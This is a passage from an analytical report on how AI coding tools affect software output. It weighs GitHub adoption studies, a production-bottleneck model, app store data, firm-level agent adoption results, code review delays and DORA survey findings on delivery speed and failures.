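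They then matched each adopter with someone who never visibly adopted any of the tools and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For tools dated by subscription, a commit and a pull request in the same week were enough. Among those who qualified, they chose the person whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

Suppose an adopter averaged 4 commits a week before adopting the tool and 9 a week about six months later, a rise of 125%. If the match went from 4 to 4.4 over the same months a year earlier, a rise of 10%, the estimated effect of the tool is 115%.

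People tend to try new tools when they are busy, so comparing adopters with people who were idle that day would make any tool look good. The one-year gap reduces the chance that a match was also using AI, since by 2025 many developers did so without leaving a public trace.

The table shows the estimated effects on weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
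|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | about +30% |

The last column contains the study's headline results. Demirer and colleagues calculated them by adding gains measured in two groups, people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. The total for releases leaves out autonomous agents because the data can't show how much an agent contributed to a release. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 145%, roughly five times the gain in releases.

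"Projects" means the repositories a developer committed to that week, whether or not anyone finished anything. The release measure takes the projects a developer worked on in the past 12 weeks and counts how many published a version that week. Someone who contributes to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases, even if no project releases more often. A project that publishes twice in a week counts only once.

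The estimates are also averages of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 150. Gains were much smaller among the most active developers. In a separate calculation, interactive agents raised commits by about 12% among the tenth of developers who had made the most commits, but didn't raise releases among the tenth with the most releases.

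### How reliable the matching is

Output followed similar trends in both groups before adoption, but people may still have adopted agents just as they were starting a big piece of work. Because of the one-year gap, the estimated effect of AI would also include any general change in how developers used GitHub between 2024 and 2025.

Demirer and colleagues tested for the first problem by applying the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. They dated its adoption from a configuration file, as they did for Claude Code. Docker adopters made 23% more commits six months later and had 12% more releases, compared with 109% and 20% for interactive agents.

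If the whole Docker effect came from people being busy, subtracting it would still leave agents raising commits by about 86%. It would leave a gain of only 8% in releases, which is within the margin of error of zero. Docker probably does help people release software, so this subtraction probably understates the agents' effect. Even so, the evidence that agents increase releases is much weaker than the evidence that they increase commits.

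The release gain also varied by tool. It was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and interactive use of Codex. Only about 12% of the adoptions enter the release estimate, because the method includes only people who had a release in the weeks before adoption. Those people may gain less from agents than the average adopter. If so, some of the drop from the commit gain to the release gain comes from comparing different people.

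Other studies also found gains in coding. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, in randomized trials with 4,867 developers at three companies. The matched estimate of 36% more commits is compatible with that result, though commits and completed tasks are different measures and the trials didn't include agents. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) compared 5,838 Claude Code adopters with people who hadn't adopted it yet, rather than with people from a year earlier. Adopters made 41 more commits a month and contributed to 1.5 more repositories.

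### A model of production with a bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Developers assemble lines of code into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. How much the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Extra code can compensate for limited review if the elasticity is high, but if it is well below 1, the project needs both in fairly fixed proportions.

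When code grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor G:

G = [wA^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and w is the weight of code relative to human effort. Suppose the two have equal weights (w = 0.5) and σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Ten times as much code then gives:

G = (0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

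Ten times the code produces only 26% more output. Doubling the code would produce 21% more, and even unlimited code would produce only about 26% more, a ceiling that the paper's appendix also gives. If AI also doubled what people achieve in each hour of review, output would rise far more, to about 2.5 times its original level.

The value of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The best fit gives code a weight of 0.75 at every stage, not 0.5. Starting from the 228% rise in lines and applying the formula five times gives the following gains:

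| Stage | Gain from the model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, no increase in code alone could raise releases by more than about 9.5%, but releases rose 20% with interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues take results like this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If so, pass-through should improve as agents take over more of the work between writing code and releasing it.

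The elasticity estimate deserves little weight because the model fits two adjustable values to only five results and assumes that nobody shifts time from writing to review when writing gets faster. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the elasticity as suggestive.

Much of the 228% rise in lines changed may also have nothing to do with autocomplete. People who adopted Docker changed 183% more lines, and people who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, changed 179% more, though the GitHub Pro estimate is very imprecise. A smaller initial rise would make the later drop look less steep, and the fitted elasticity would probably be higher. The general point that work people still do by hand limits the gain is therefore more credible than the precise value of 0.25.

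### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. Because a release is worth little if nobody uses it, they also looked at three of the stores to measure how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months after release.

The number of new apps rose substantially in some stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Google Play had been getting fewer new apps each year, but the number stabilized and partly recovered. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

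Total use of the new apps didn't rise in any of the three stores with usage data. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads from 18% to 31%.

The data don't establish Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the extra apps failed to help people find ones that suited them better. Suppose the number of apps released on the App Store each month doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. People could be choosing from a larger number of useful apps while spending the same total time on them.

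A lot of software also never appears in app stores, including most of what companies build for themselves, such as an agent-built tool that saves one accounting department a day a week. But the result is still a reason for caution about the benefit term in the cost model. If an agent makes it cheap to release an app that ten people try once, any later upkeep is likely to cost more than the app is worth.

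### Firms that adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied software written inside companies. Its data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data link code on GitHub to the tasks in each firm's planning system.

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences with staggered adoption. If one firm adopts agents in March and another waits until October, the second serves as a comparison for the first in the months between. They defend the parallel trends assumption by arguing that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible for many firms, but some early adopters may have been reorganizing their engineering at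 the same time.

| Average change after adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks resolved | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |
| Whole projects or features completed | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

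The coding gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages across everyone in the firm, including people who barely use the tools.

Firms mark a task as resolved once the finished code is in use, so resolved tasks are a closer measure of released software than merges are. Agents are unlikely to have raised the number of resolved tasks by more than 12%, so probably at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests reached this stage. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms had started to put more work into each task. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

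A gain too small for the study to detect could still be worthwhile. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and the agent costs another $6,000, a 2% rise in useful output would pay for the agent. Firms could also have benefited by doing the same work with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

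The paper's 14 November revision covers 655 firms and uses data up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The estimates above are from the August version.

#### Review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton point to code review as the reason agents increase released software less than they increase code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments.

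Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The August figures roughly match the claim about size, since 30% more lines across 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer. If requested changes did nearly double, larger pull requests don't fully explain the increase. The drafts may have been worse, which would fit METR's finding that maintainers would reject many fixes that pass the tests. Or reviewers may have become stricter, as the article mentions that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages.

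When a team gets more pull requests and each takes longer to review, the two increases multiply. Suppose a team spent 50 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests, at 30 minutes each. With 123 pull requests at 40 minutes each, review takes 82 hours. The extra 32 hours come from people who would otherwise be finishing other work, often the most senior people on the team. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from the study's interviews whose project's only approver could look at the engineer's work just once a week or so.

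Adding an automated reviewer may not solve this. If reviewers mostly send back poor drafts, the firm would gain more by having the agent check and correct its work before a person sees it.

### Why low pass-through is not a maintenance cost

Several different situations produce the same pass-through numbers, so these results can't show that firms use up their gains from agents on fixing bad code.

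| Cause of low pass-through | What happens to the extra code | Upkeep after merging | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review queue | It waits, or reviewers reject it | None until someone merges it | Number and age of open pull requests |
| Weak demand | The firm releases it, but few people use it | Ordinary, with little benefit to justify it | Use of each feature |
| Unmeasured quality | It improves tests, speed or reliability without completing more tasks | Possibly lower | Failures, and time spent on later changes |
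| Heavy maintenance | Developers spend the time they saved on repairs | Higher | Repair hours, by who or what wrote the code |

A review queue mainly delays releases. If a team opens 123 pull requests a week and can review only 100, then 230 will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new one will wait more than two weeks. Users get the benefit late or never, and developers' work on the waiting code is wasted if the code becomes outdated. But the code the team merges may be no harder to maintain than before. Hiring a reviewer or opening fewer pull requests would shorten the queue without changing the quality of any code.

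Recent data fit this explanation. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the testing company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, analysed more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Typical daily test activity on unfinished work had risen by 40% since the first quarter, but most teams weren't delivering faster. CircleCI sells tools for this problem, but it can at least see how much work teams have started.

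Weak demand reduces the benefit of releasing more software but doesn't change its cost. A firm could release twice as many well-written features and find that customers ignore most of them because it chose the wrong ones to build.

The number of resolved tasks could understate or overstate the gain from agents because it doesn't measure quality. A developer who uses the saved time to write better tests resolves no extra tasks this month, but the project may have fewer failures next year. Developers may also have an agent fix small annoyances that they never record as tasks, so the count would miss that output. If agents complete the same tasks with code that is harder to change, the count overstates the gain.

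Maintenance can even raise the measures of output. Fixing a reported bug counts as resolving a task, and a project that publishes a faulty version and then an urgent repair has made two releases instead of one. Agents that created more bugs could therefore increase both resolved tasks and releases, which would make pass-through look better. The growth in complexity after projects adopt agents is more direct evidence about maintenance, although it doesn't measure the hours spent either.

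In the cost model, Chen and Stratton's results are evidence that the review cost is higher and that benefits arrive more slowly than the code. They barely narrow the range of plausible values for monthly upkeep.

### Delivery speed and failures

DORA, a research group at Google, runs an annual survey of software workers that comes closer to measuring repair work. It covers throughput, meaning how quickly and often teams deliver changes, and instability, meaning how often those changes fail or need urgent repair. The latest full survey, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), gathered answers from nearly 5,000 people.

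Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, and again with higher instability. DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to work faster, but the systems around them can't yet handle the pace safely. It describes AI as an amplifier that makes well-run organizations better and badly run ones worse.

These results are associations between people's survey answers, though the report sometimes describes them as effects of AI. According to a passage quoted in RedMonk (2025), DORA estimates how two people with the same traits, environment and processes would differ if one used AI more than the other. A survey can't fully control for those factors. For example, teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and have more failures. The answers also don't show whether AI wrote the changes that failed.

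When a team delivers more changes and a larger share of them fail, the two increases multiply, so repair work grows faster than output. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, says that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. A team that delivers 100 changes a month would have 5 failures at 5%. If it delivered 130 at 6%, it would have 7.8, a rise of 56%. At four hours per repair, that is about 11 more hours a month, which 30 useful extra changes would easily justify, but the balance would be different if one of the failures were a day-long outage.

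The same post also gives much more alarming figures, with incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. Both could be true of the same teams only if their pull requests had fallen by more than half, but agents normally increase the number of pull requests. The two figures probably come from different data, and neither is a reliable estimate of how much agents increase failures.

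Stability may also have improved since DORA's survey. Confident Commit reports that the pass rate for tests on teams' main code has risen from a five-year low, and that developers now repair broken code sooner. Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a release works for users, but if AI-written code were steadily overwhelming these teams, their main code would probably be breaking more often.
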